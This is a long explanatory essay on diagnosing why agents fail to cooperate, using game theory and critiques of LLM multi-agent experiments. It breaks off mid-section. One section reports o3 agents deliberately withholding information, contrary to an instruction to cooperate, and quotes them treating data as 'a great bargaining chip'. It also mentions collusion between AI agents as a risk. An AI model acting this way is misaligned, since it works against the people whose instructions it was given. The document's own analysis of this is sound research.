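# Diagnosing why agents fail to cooperate by adding one remedy at a time

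## Three causes of failed cooperation and the remedy each should respond to

Cooperation fails when agents end up with one outcome although they could have reached another that all of them would have preferred. The agents can be people, firms, states or computer programs. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers three explanations. In a coordination failure, the agents are wrong or unsure about what the others will do, so they miss a good outcome that none of them would want to leave once there. In defection, an agent takes an action that gives it a better result at the others' expense, whatever it expects them to do and whatever it agreed with them. In a bargaining failure, several outcomes would be better for everyone than the one they end up with, but the agents prefer different ones and don't agree on any.

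Two neighbouring farmers could both water their fields from a new channel, but by spring nobody has dug it. Perhaps each was willing to dig one half but doubted that the other would, and half a channel carries no water. Perhaps one farmer's digging would have watered both farms, so each left the work to the other. Or perhaps both were willing to dig and trusted each other to, but they wanted different routes and neither had given way by the time the ground froze. The three cases differ in what the farmers believed and what each stood to gain, but a visitor would see the same dry fields in all of them and could not tell which had happened.

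Each cause also needs a different remedy. A telephone call would have solved the problem for the farmers who doubted each other. It would have done little for the pair who were waiting for free water, because a farmer who has promised to dig still saves a winter's labour by staying in. That pair needed a contract with a penalty for not digging. The pair who quarrelled over the route needed a surveyor to choose it for them. An experimenter can therefore look for the cause of a failure by rerunning the same interaction with one remedy added and checking whether the agents do better.

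### Four small games

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions from which no agent can gain by changing only its own action. An action is dominant if it leaves an agent better off than any alternative would, whatever the others do. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves at least one agent better off and none worse off.

Four games for two agents isolate the causes. In each pair of payoffs, agent 1's comes first.

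| Game (first action / second action) | Both take the first | Only agent 1 takes the first | Only agent 2 takes the first | Both take the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination (A / B) | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 10, 10 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 6, 6 | 0, 10 | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Battle of the Sexes (A / B) | 10, 7 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

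In a pure coordination game with two options, the agents only need to choose the same one. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and neither agent prefers one to the other, but two agents who choose at random will fail to match half the time.

The Stag Hunt is an assurance problem, in which cooperating is an agent's best choice if the other agent cooperates but leaves it worse off if the other does not. Hunting hare always yields 3. Hunting stag yields 10 if the other agent also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so stag has the higher expected payoff whenever an agent thinks the chance that the other will join is above 30 percent. Both agents hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. Agents stay at the hare equilibrium only because each doubts that the other will hunt stag.

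In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is dominant because it adds 4 to an agent's payoff if the other cooperates and 2 if the other defects. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation would give each agent three times the payoff. Better beliefs do not help, because an agent gains most from defecting when it is certain the other will cooperate.

The Battle of the Sexes is named after a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Either match is an equilibrium. Agent 1 prefers A and agent 2 prefers B, but both prefer their worse match to a mismatch. If neither has a reason to be the one who yields, the symmetric equilibrium is for each to choose its favourite at random with probability 10/17. They then match a little under half the time and average about 4.1 each, less than the 7 that the yielding agent gets in a match.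 Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, describes this game as a minimal model of a bargaining problem, meaning a situation with several self-enforcing agreements that all parties prefer to no agreement but rank differently. Real bargaining also unfolds over time, with offers, counteroffers and holding out, and usually neither side knows the least that the other would accept.

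A log of the play may not show why cooperation failed. If the actions did not match and both agents got nothing, the game could be pure coordination or the Battle of the Sexes. If both agents held back, it could be the Stag Hunt or the Prisoner's Dilemma. Even an experimenter who wrote the payoffs may not know which game the agents were playing, because the agents may care about things the payoffs leave out, such as fairness or keeping their word, or may have misread the rules. Most tasks of interest, such as sharing a fishery or negotiating a contract, have no payoff table and can involve several causes at once.

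### One change against a baseline

An experiment that adds a remedy has at least two arms, or experimental conditions. In the baseline arm, the agents face the task as it stands. In the other arm, the same kind of agents face the same task with the same information and number of rounds, plus one remedy. If Y is the average joint payoff, the effect of the remedy is Y(baseline + remedy) − Y(baseline). The average must cover many separate groups, because half of all random pairs will succeed in pure coordination by luck alone.

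To infer a cause from that difference, the experimenter has to assume that the remedy removes the cause it targets and changes nothing else. Without the second assumption, a positive effect shows only that these agents cooperate when given the remedy, not that they failed because they lacked it. For example, if the experimenter fines either agent 20 points for choosing anything but A, two agents in a pure coordination game will match every time, even though neither was tempted to cheat. The fine worked because both agents could infer from it which option to choose, and a one-word message would have done the same without a penalty.

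Chicken is a more natural example. Suppose a referee fines each defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma 3 points, which is too little to make cooperating dominant. Mutual cooperation still pays 6 each, a lone defector now gets 7 while the cooperator gets 0, and two defectors lose 1 each. Each agent now does best by defecting against a cooperator and cooperating against a defector, which makes the game Chicken. Stein (1982), in *Coordination and collaboration*, a study of why states set up joint rules, noted that Chicken has two remedies. The players can settle by convention which of them gives way, or they can bind each other to the compromise in which both cooperate. Either remedy would work alone, so an experimenter who tried only binding agreements might attribute the whole failure to defection, while one who tried only a convention might attribute it to something else.

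It is also easy to make the opposite error and dismiss a remedy because it fails alone. Two causes can operate together, and then removing one may change nothing. If agents cannot agree on a deal and would break any deal they made, a referee who punishes breaches has no deal to enforce, and a deal recommended by a third party gets broken by both sides. The agents cooperate only when they have both the referee and the third party.

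Someone who only wants the agents to cooperate can perhaps stop once they find a sufficient remedy. The cause matters when some remedies take more resources than others, or when the next task will differ from this one. It is wasteful to police agents that only needed to talk, and a fine that happened to show agents the right action will not help them in a task where it doesn't show them one.

### What each remedy should do in each game

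Each of the three causes has a corresponding remedy. Cheap talk is messages that bind nobody and leave payoffs unchanged. Enforcement is a penalty, payment or automatic execution that makes defection unprofitable or impossible. An imposed division is a split of the gains that the experimenter or a third party chooses. The division can be binding or only recommended, and the predictions below assume it is only recommended.

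| Game | Cheap talk | Enforcement | Imposed division (recommended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | Fixes it: each agent wants the other to know its choice | No effect: nobody gains by deviating | No effect: both matches already pay 10 each |
| Stag Hunt | Fixes it: if the other will hunt stag, stag is the best reply | Fixes it: a large enough penalty on hare makes stag the better choice even alone | No effect: the shares are already equal |
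| Prisoner's Dilemma | No effect: defecting pays more whatever the other says | Fixes it: a large enough fine makes cooperating dominant | No effect: calling 6 each fair does not remove the gain from defecting |
| Battle of the Sexes | Partial: each agent argues for its own favourite | No effect: both deals already hold by themselves, and a penalty does not choose between them | Fixes it: once both expect the named deal, neither gains by leaving it |

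*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report of the Cooperative AI Foundation, observes that when agents have the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce its action and the rest can follow, since the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the Stag Hunt, an agent could say "stag" and then hunt hare, but with the payoffs above it has no motive to do so. Hunting hare yields 3 whether or not the other agent hunts stag, so a hare hunter gains nothing by misleading the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector wants the other agent to cooperate, so every defector would promise cooperation and the promise carries no information.

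The effect of talk is least clear-cut in the Battle of the Sexes. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed a problem of the same form, in which firms decide whether to enter a market with room for only one. He showed that cheap talk achieves partial but never complete coordination if interests conflict even slightly. Suppose, with the payoffs above, that both agents announce an action at the same moment, play it if the announcements agree, and otherwise fall back on the random equilibrium. By a rough calculation, in the symmetric equilibrium of this longer game the chance of a match rises from 48 to about 71 percent and each agent's expected payoff from 4.1 to about 6.1. Further rounds of announcements bring the payoff closer to 7 but never past it, while a perfectly coordinated pair would average 8.5. So an experimenter who finds that talk helped somewhat cannot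 rule out a bargaining failure. More generally, Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected two simple views common among economists, that talk generally leads to efficient outcomes and that nobody should ever believe it.

The effect of enforcement depends on the size of the penalty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting adds at most 4 to an agent's payoff, so a fine above 4 makes cooperating dominant. In the Stag Hunt, a fine above 3 on hare makes stag the better choice even for an agent that expects to hunt alone. Enforcement can therefore produce cooperation even where no agent was exploiting another, so its success does not distinguish the Stag Hunt from the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents' response to talk does distinguish them, at least in theory. In the Battle of the Sexes, a penalty for breaking an agreement has no effect until the agents have made one.

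A recommended division works in the Battle of the Sexes because once both agents expect the same match, neither gains by deviating from it. The third party can even choose the match by flipping a coin that both agents see, which gives each an expected payoff of 8.5. A binding division can change the incentives themselves. If the experimenter pools the winnings in the Prisoner's Dilemma and pays each agent half, each gets 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 2 when both defect. Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, so the division has removed the temptation to defect. An experimenter who did not notice this might report a bargaining failure, even though the agents had nothing to bargain over.

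These twelve predictions are hypotheses, and experiments with people and language models will qualify several of them. They assume that agents understand the game, care only about their own payoffs and play once. An agent that dislikes breaking its word is not really playing the Prisoner's Dilemma above, even if the experimenter pays exactly those sums.

Repeating a Prisoner's Dilemma can turn it into a Stag Hunt, where talk might work. Suppose two agents have a 3 in 4 chance of playing again after each round, and each chooses either to always defect or to cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. Two conditional cooperators expect a total of 24 each, and two defectors expect 8 each. If a conditional cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator expects 6 and the defector 16. These payoffs have the same order as those in a Stag Hunt. A forum essay, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas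 are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, argues that most situations people describe as Prisoner's Dilemmas offer some means of enforcement and so are really Stag Hunts, and that most of those are disputes over which equilibrium to settle on. "Most" is a strong word here, because the claim depends on which situations one counts. But Fearon makes the related technical point that practically every indefinitely repeated game with mixed motives can be a bargaining problem in the basic sense, because repetition creates so many equilibria to disagree about.

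### Origins in the study of international cooperation

Much of the work on matching remedies to types of problem comes from political scientists who asked how states cooperate with no government above them. Stein distinguished dilemmas of common interests from dilemmas of common aversions. In a dilemma of common interests, with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the main case, states that each act alone reach an outcome they all dislike. They need what he called collaboration, which means formal rules, monitoring of possible cheats and some way to secure compliance. In a dilemma of common aversions, states want to avoid a particular outcome, and coordination through a convention is enough. Such a convention is self-enforcing in the strict sense that an actor that departs from it suffers at once, without anybody having to retaliate. Fearon lists arms limitation talks and the International Coffee Agreement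 among Stein's examples of collaboration, and product standards and rules for radio and air traffic among his examples of coordination.

Assurance games, such as the Stag Hunt, fit neither dilemma. They have two equilibria, and everybody prefers the same one. Stein thought that states in this situation need at most information about each other's preferences, and he suggested extradition treaties as an example.

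Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, objected to the habit of treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of collective action. He compared it with a coordination model while varying the number of strategies, rounds and players and the distribution of power. He found that the two problems have different implications for how formal, stable and adaptable an institution will be. Martin, in *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, later applied the same reasoning to organisations with many member states. She expected them to be a feasible and efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems.

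Fearon thought it was a mistake to choose between the two labels. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, and the parties disagree about which is best, so they first face a bargaining problem. Most treaties also leave somebody with a reason to cheat, so they then face an enforcement problem. Fearon's model includes both stages. Two states each hold out for a different deal until one gives in, and then they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. A deal is easier to enforce if a state gains little by cheating, if the other side detects cheating quickly, if the states lose a lot when cooperation breaks down, and if they care about the future.

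Caring about the future also makes them haggle longer. Let the deals be worth x and y to state 1 (with x the larger) and 1 − x and 1 − y to state 2, let c₁ and c₂ be what each state loses per unit of time without cooperation, and let r be the rate at which both discount the future. In any equilibrium in which the states do not settle immediately, the expected time to agreement is

(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

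With deals worth 0.7 and 0.3 to state 1 and costs of 0.5 each, the wait is 0.25/r, where r is the discount rate. This is 2.5 units of time at a discount rate of 0.1 and 25 at a rate of 0.01. The state that holds out longer gets the better deal for the whole life of the agreement, and patient states value that more. The model allows only two deals, which Fearon admits is artificial, and it has other equilibria in which one side concedes at once.

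The two stages interact, which makes it harder to interpret tests that add one remedy at a time. States that expect cheating under every possible deal have no reason to negotiate seriously, so a setting without enforcement may show no sign of a dispute over terms. Once agreements are enforceable, the terms become worth fighting over. An experimenter who added enforcement could therefore find little improvement and wrongly conclude that defection had never been a problem.

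### Miscoordination and conflict among AI agents

Hammond and colleagues classify failures among AI agents by the agents' objectives. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same objective, and conflict is failure among agents with different ones. (Their third category, collusion, covers cooperation that outsiders do not want.) Two members of a team that wins or loses together have the same objective. Two agents that want a prize only one of them can win do not, because their objectives are symmetric rather than identical.

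Their illustration of miscoordination is nearly a remedy test in reverse, since it adds a cause of failure and keeps the task the same. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model. One was trained to follow American driving rules and yield to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other to follow Indian rules and yield to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40. Incompatible conventions are the obvious explanation, though fine-tuning might also have made the models worse drivers, which would be a competence failure unrelated to strategy.

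Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that leaves room for a Pareto improvement. This covers both an overfished lake and a war over territory, so it does not separate defection from bargaining failure. The same ambiguity appears in their discussion of GovSim, a benchmark in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested sustained the resource in only 54 percent of cases. Hammond and colleagues present this result as a social dilemma, in which selfish incentives work against the common good. A few pages later, they cite the same study to illustrate the danger that parties who could split a resource in several ways will make incompatible demands on it. Either problem could explain a collapsed fishery, but the two call for different remedies, and the survival rate is not evidence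 for one over the other.

Hammond and colleagues attribute bargaining failure to private information. An agent that does not know what the other side will accept has to weigh a better share against the risk of refusal, and sometimes it asks for too much. They doubt that more capable AI will remove this risk by default, because it comes from strategic incentives. But bargaining can also fail when no agent has private information, as in the random equilibrium of the Battle of the Sexes.

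The two classifications put bargaining failure in different categories. Stein put disputes over which equilibrium to choose under coordination, because whichever one the parties settle on will be self-enforcing, whereas Hammond and colleagues put them under conflict, because the parties want different things. Both descriptions are true, but a scheme with two categories can reflect only one of them.

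*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between pure coordination problems, bargaining problems and social dilemmas. It defines a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria (equilibria where no party can be made better off without making another worse off) over which the parties' preferences conflict, for instance because they hold different principles of fairness. The simplest example is a lopsided Battle of the Sexes that pays 4 and 1 if the agents match on one option and 2 each if they match on the other. Neither agent gains anything from a mismatch, so there is no defection for a penalty to deter. The categories can overlap, which the paper shows with a game that is both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Two agents collect coins on a grid and do best in total by picking up certain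 coins together, but one of them profits more from this than the other, and each can also take coins for itself alone.

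## Checking that the agents could have succeeded

Diagnosing any of the three causes assumes that the agents were able to do what the better outcome required. Suppose instead that neither of the two farmers knew how to dig a channel with a steady slope. Neither a telephone call nor a contract with a penalty would have gotten water to their fields. An experimenter who had tried both might suspect that the farmers disagreed about the route and send the surveyor. His pegs would show them how deep to dig as well as where, so the water would run. The experimenter would then report a bargaining failure, even though the farmers had never disagreed.

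The farmers' problem was a competence failure, in which an agent misses the good outcome because it cannot carry out the necessary steps, whatever its incentives or beliefs. These agents may not respond to any remedy, or may respond to one meant for a different problem. Before adding a remedy, an experimenter therefore needs to know how well the group could have done under the rules, and whether these agents can do their own part when nothing depends on the others' choices.

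### The ceiling and the recovered share

The ceiling is the result agents reach when they all follow the best joint policy under the same rules. In a game with a payoff table, it is the largest joint payoff in the table. For a longer task, the experimenter usually has to write a program that plays well for every agent. If the baseline is close to the ceiling, there is little failure to explain.

The ceiling also gives a scale on which to measure remedies. The recovered share is the part of the gap between baseline and ceiling that a remedy closes:

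(remedy − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

A share of 0 means the remedy changed nothing, 1 means it closed the whole gap, and a negative share means it made things worse. In the Battle of the Sexes with the earlier payoffs, one round of announcements closes (6.1 − 4.1) / (8.5 − 4.1) ≈ 0.45 of the gap.

A percentage gain over the baseline is easier to compute because it doesn't require a ceiling, but it is misleading when the baseline is low. If agents complete 2 of a possible 100 tasks and a remedy raises that to 6, the gain is 200 percent, but the agents are still 94 tasks short of the ceiling. For any one group of agents, percentage gain and the share of the gap closed rank remedies in the same order, because both divide the same gain by a constant. The rankings can differ when the experimenter compares agents with different baselines.

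The recovered share is unreliable when agents already perform near the ceiling. If they complete 95 tasks out of 100, a chance difference of two tasks amounts to 40 percent of the gap. If the experimenter sets the ceiling too low, every share comes out too large.

### Testing competence without the partners

A scripted ceiling shows that a program can do the task, but a language model or a person may still be unable to. The simplest competence check gives one agent everything the group knows and lets it work alone. Psychologists have a standard design for this, the hidden profile, in which each member of a group holds some facts that the others lack and nobody can find the right option from their own facts. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapts it to language models and adds a "Full Profile" condition, in which an agent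 has all the facts from the outset. A single agent can solve every task in that condition, so if a group of the same agents fails when the facts are split among them, individual reasoning is not the cause. Human groups also reach the correct answer significantly less often when the facts are split than when everyone is fully informed, according to a meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) that *Consilience* (2026) summarises. The groups talked much more about facts they all shared than about facts only one member had.

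A solo run doesn't test how well agents ask for information, explain what they know and combine it, and they can be bad at that too. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 language models on mazes and found that models which did very well alone did reliably worse when working with an identical copy of themselves. The drop seemed especially severe in distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) uses a similar task. Two agents get maps of the same maze with some cells hidden, and their prompt explains that the two maps together are enough to solve it. Their results are compared with those of a solo agent that has the complete map. Both partners want to reach the same goal, so neither gains by defecting, but they may still do worse than the solo agent because they fail to share what they know or fail to agree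 on a move.

*Silo-Bench* (2026) found a competence failure of this sort in 1,620 experiments in which information was spread across several agents. The agents actively exchanged information but consistently failed to integrate it. An experimenter who gave such agents a better channel would see many messages but little improvement, and might try enforcement next, not knowing what else to do.

A more informative check keeps the interaction going and takes over only part of it.

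### Ten agents that can help each other for free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) includes a check of this kind in an experiment on eight language models from 2025. Ten agents, all running the same model, play for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with its own set. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes and at no cost. The sender keeps a copy of what it sends, and a public directory shows who holds what. An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits, and then gets a new one. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from the task but doesn't reduce the sender's.

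The prompt tells every agent to cooperate with the others to maximise the system's overall revenue. An agent's own revenue depends only on the tasks it submits, so sending a piece does not change it. Yadav and colleagues call this difference between the instruction and the agent's own payoff the instruction–utility gap. Withholding a piece is therefore not defection in the usual sense, because the agent earns nothing by it and because agents that followed the instruction would all have the same goal.

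Withholding brings no benefit in any single transfer, but over 20 rounds a selfish agent might gain by holding back a piece until another agent hands one over in return. Such haggling might make sense for an agent that ignored the instruction and expected the others to ignore it too.

To find out how many tasks the agents could complete, Yadav and colleagues wrote a script that requests every missing piece from every agent listed as holding it, sends whatever others request, and submits each task as soon as it is complete. Agents request pieces in one round and submit in the next, so each task takes two rounds and the group should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. The script averaged 204 because copies of pieces spread, so agents sometimes already hold what a new task needs.

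The rules allow a higher score than the script's 204, because agents can send pieces that nobody requested, as some models did. If every agent sent all its pieces to all the others in the first round, each could submit two tasks in every later round, for a total of about 380. However, the prompt describes sending as a reply to a request, so 204 is a fair standard for agents that follow the obvious routine. Using 380 as the ceiling would lower every recovered share reported below but would not change the order of the remedies for each model.

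At baseline, Gemini-2.5-Pro completed 161.0 tasks, or 78.9 percent of the scripted ceiling, and GPT-4.1-mini completed 11.8, or 5.8 percent. OpenAI's o3 completed 34.4, about a third of the 102.8 completed by the weaker o3-mini. Yadav and colleagues also compared the scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between models' answers, and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation (r = 0.16, p = 0.71). With only eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so the test could have missed a substantial relationship, though the finding that o3 completed fewer tasks than o3-mini is much firmer.

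Besides counting completed tasks, Yadav and colleagues measured two steps toward completing them. The response rate is the number of truthful sends as a percentage of incoming requests, and unrequested sends can push it above 100%. Pipeline efficiency is the percentage of tasks an agent submitted out of those for which it held all four pieces.

The definition of the second measure, pipeline efficiency, changes partway through the paper. When Yadav and colleagues doubled the number of agents to 20, they reported that Gemini-2.5-Pro's pipeline efficiency fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent, and they interpreted such drops as evidence that crowding makes agents slow to submit. But the 73.2 percent is the number of tasks completed, 292.6, divided by a nominal 400. The same calculation with ten agents gives 80.5 percent, so the real decline is about 7 points. For DeepSeek-R1, the decline is large under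 either definition, since 20 agents completed slightly fewer tasks than ten had.

### Automating one side of the exchange

Yadav and colleagues ran two more arms to separate unwilling agents from incompetent ones. In Auto-Request, the system asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf in every round, and the agents decide whether to send, so low output is supposed to indicate a lack of cooperation. In Auto-Fulfill, the system truthfully answers every request, and the agents decide what to request and when to submit, so low output is supposed to indicate a lack of competence. The table gives the tasks completed in each arm as a percentage of the scripted ceiling.

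| Model | Baseline | Auto-Request | Auto-Fulfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9 | 99.1 | 89.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | 90.7 | 80.3 |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | 17.2 | 92.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | 70.5 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | 18.6 | 95.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5 | 86.4 | 25.6 |
| o3 | 16.9 | 15.2 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | 30.1 | 14.4 |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini fail mainly at cooperation, because each scores above 90 percent when the system does the sending but below 20 percent when the agents must do it. They find cooperation largely intact in Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and weaknesses in both cooperation and competence in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The plain-language summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* distinguishes models that were unwilling to help from models that were unable to act competently.

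Gemini-2.5-Flash fits this scheme best. Its agents readily fulfilled requests but were poor at making them. It did no better when the system answered its agents' requests, but it recovered about 80 percent of the gap when the system made the requests for them.

The result for o3-mini is harder to accept. It completed half of the possible tasks at baseline but only 17.2 percent with automatic requests. Those requests cover everything an agent needs, so if the agents had kept sending and submitting as before, output should have risen or stayed level. Automating the requests must have changed how the agents handled the other steps, so the 17.2 percent cannot measure how willing they were to send at baseline. Their response rate at baseline was 94.6 percent, though another table in the paper gives 70.5 percent for what seem to be the same runs. Agents that refuse to help would be unlikely to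 reach either rate, or to complete 102.8 tasks that each needed four pieces, most of them from other agents.

The detailed results in the appendix suggest that the extra losses came from agents not submitting tasks when they already had every piece. With automatic requests, o3-mini's response rate fell to 76.5 percent, and its pipeline efficiency fell from 95.4 to 60.7 percent. GPT-5-mini's response rate rose from 45.4 to 65.0 percent, but its output halved and its pipeline efficiency fell from 95.1 to 70.5 percent. Yadav and colleagues had attributed any shortfall in this arm to withholding, delaying or altering information, which doesn't cover failing to submit. Perhaps the repeated requests crowded out everything else in the prompt, or agents that no longer wrote their own requests lost track of their tasks. The experiment cannot separate these possibilities. An arm that replayed the requests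 the agents had made for themselves at baseline would come closer to isolating the decision to send.

Auto-Fulfill has a different flaw, which is that it removes the work of sending along with the choice to send. To send a piece, an agent must name the recipient and the piece exactly and copy out the piece's value. An agent that got any of this wrong at baseline would look as if it were withholding, and would improve just as much as one that was withholding once the system took over. High scores in this arm therefore show that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini can request and submit, but not that they could have sent the pieces and chose not to. Yadav and colleagues partly concede this when they write that agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send.

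Pipeline efficiency has the same problem when used to measure competence. For o3, it rose from 44.6 percent at baseline to 100 percent in Auto-Fulfill, although the model and submission rules were the same. Yadav and colleagues nevertheless describe it as independent of cooperation.

Results from games of different lengths are also evidence against a fixed unwillingness to cooperate. In ten-round games, GPT-5-mini had a 100 percent response rate and completed 65.8 of 100 possible tasks. In 20-round games, it completed about 38 percent of the possible tasks. Agents in the longer games have more time to fall out with each other, but they also have a longer history of messages and actions to read, so either could explain the decline.

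### Three remedies, rescaled

Yadav and colleagues then tried three remedies on the original task. The policy remedy adds three instructions to the prompt: request all the information you need, send information to agents who requested it, and submit tasks as soon as you can. The bonus remedy pays the sender $1,000 for each piece of information it shares, a tenth of the value of a task. The limited visibility remedy hides the public system messages, the agent's memory of its own earlier thoughts, and the board that shows every agent's revenue.

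Each cell below gives the percentage gain over the baseline, as Yadav and colleagues report it, followed by the recovered share. The recovered share is calculated from the task counts in their appendix and the ceiling of 204.

| Model | Policy | Bonus | Limited visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% / 17% | +190.7% / 39% | +22.1% / 4% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% / 62% | +74.5% / 47% | +48.8% / 31% |
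| o3-mini | +25.3% / 26% | +19.6% / 20% | +29.4% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% / 66% | +46.8% / 40% | +26.2% / 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% / 4% | +20.3% / 1% | +113.6% / 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% / 9% | +9.6% / 4% | +3.5% / 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% / 11% | −4.7% / −9% | −15.0% / −28% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% / 9% | +1.1% / 4% | +0.5% / 2% |

If each model's best remedy is ranked by percentage gain, the top four are o3 with the bonus, GPT-4.1-mini with limited visibility, GPT-5-mini with the policy and DeepSeek-R1 with the policy. Ranking them by recovered share instead puts DeepSeek-R1 first, then GPT-5-mini, then o3, with GPT-4.1-mini far behind. The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, from 34.4 tasks to 100.0, but left about 61 percent of the gap open. Limited visibility more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output, from 11.8 tasks to 25.2.

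These shares come from five runs per arm. The 95 percent interval for o3 with the bonus is 89.2 to 110.8 tasks, which puts the recovered share between roughly 32 and 45 percent, without counting error in the baseline. GPT-5-mini's baseline is 78.7 tasks in the main results and 75.2 elsewhere in the paper, but using the lower figure changes its shares by only about a percentage point. The negative shares for Claude Sonnet 4 deserve little weight, because its results varied widely and its gap was only 72 tasks.

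According to Yadav and colleagues, the policy mainly helps models that lack competence and the bonus mainly helps models that lack cooperation. If so, all three models they diagnosed as uncooperative should gain more from the bonus than from the policy. Only o3 does. The intervals for the three remedies overlap for o3-mini, so their order is unclear. GPT-5-mini gains clearly more from the policy, with 156.8 tasks against 137.3 with the bonus. Yadav and colleagues cite this gain as an example of what happens to "LLMs limited by competence", although they had earlier classed GPT-5-mini's main problem as cooperation, and it had reached 95.3 percent of the ceiling in their competence test. The policy also recovers only 9 percent of the gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which has the clearest competence problem of the eight models.

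The wording of the policy may explain GPT-5-mini's response. One of the policy's three instructions tells agents to send what others request, so the policy addresses cooperation as directly as competence. GPT-5-mini already submitted 95.1 percent of the tasks it could at baseline, which left little room for improvement in that step. An experimenter would have to test the three instructions separately to find out which one mattered. Limited visibility also combines more than one change, so its parts would need separate tests too.

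The bonus is also hard to interpret. It gives a self-interested agent a reason to send, but o3's response rate rose only from 60.1 to 68.6 percent with it. The model's pipeline efficiency rose much more, from 44.6 to 77.4 percent, although agents received nothing extra for submitting. Paying agents to share may also hint at what the experimenter wants, much as a fine can show agents which option to choose.

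### What the agents wrote about their choices

Yadav and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of motive in 8,807 "private thoughts", short explanations that the agents wrote each round and other agents could not see. They searched for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first, and called these hard defection. They did not count phrases about waiting for replies, since an agent may have an innocent reason to wait. Hard defection appeared in 39.3 percent of o3's thoughts and in none of those by Gemini-2.5-Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent wrote, "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need." Another called a piece of data "a great bargaining chip". The rules did not require trades, and agents kept whatever they sent.

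Searching for phrases does not distinguish a plan from a passing mention. "Leverage" counts as hard defection even if an agent only means that it will use some data, and a resolution to avoid withholding would probably count too. The agents' thoughts also may not have guided their choices. Yadav and colleagues say that agents produced them before selecting actions, but the prompt's reply template puts the thoughts after the list of actions, so an agent that followed the template wrote its actions first. Yadav and colleagues accept that such text may rationalise a choice, but argue that the patterns are too consistent across runs to be meaningless.

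Crude counting probably doesn't explain a difference as large as the one between o3 and the two cooperative models. But Yadav and colleagues go further and say that the thoughts confirm deliberate strategic choices in the models they had diagnosed as uncooperative. The thoughts offer little evidence of this for o3-mini, whose agents almost never wrote about withholding. Hard defection appears in 0.1 percent of its thoughts, a rate no higher than Gemini-2.5-Flash's, compared with 8.1 percent of GPT-5-mini's. The o3-mini runs in this analysis are also almost certainly not the baseline runs, because they averaged 27.2 tasks, against 102.8 at baseline.

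Unwillingness to share is a reasonable diagnosis for o3, and most of the evidence supports it. o3 could request and submit, it responded best to the bonus, and its agents wrote about leverage. But the diagnosis doesn't explain why the agents were unwilling. An agent might hold back a piece to get better terms in a trade, because it doubts that others will reciprocate, or because it wants to finish ahead of them on the revenue board. A payment for each piece sent could help in all of these cases.

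## Adding communication to test for a coordination failure

An agent may fail to cooperate only because it doubts that the others will, and hearing from them may be enough to change that. To test for this kind of coordination failure, an experimenter can run the same task without communication and again with cheap talk, which is non-binding messages that don't change the payoffs. Because the payoffs stay the same, any improvement must come from a change in what the agents expect or understand.

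### How a free message can change a choice

In a Stag Hunt with four players instead of two, each player gets 10 if all four hunt stag, and a player that hunts stag gets nothing if anybody else hunts hare. A player that hunts hare still gets 3 whatever the others do, so stag is still the better choice when p, the probability that everybody else hunts stag, is above 0.3.

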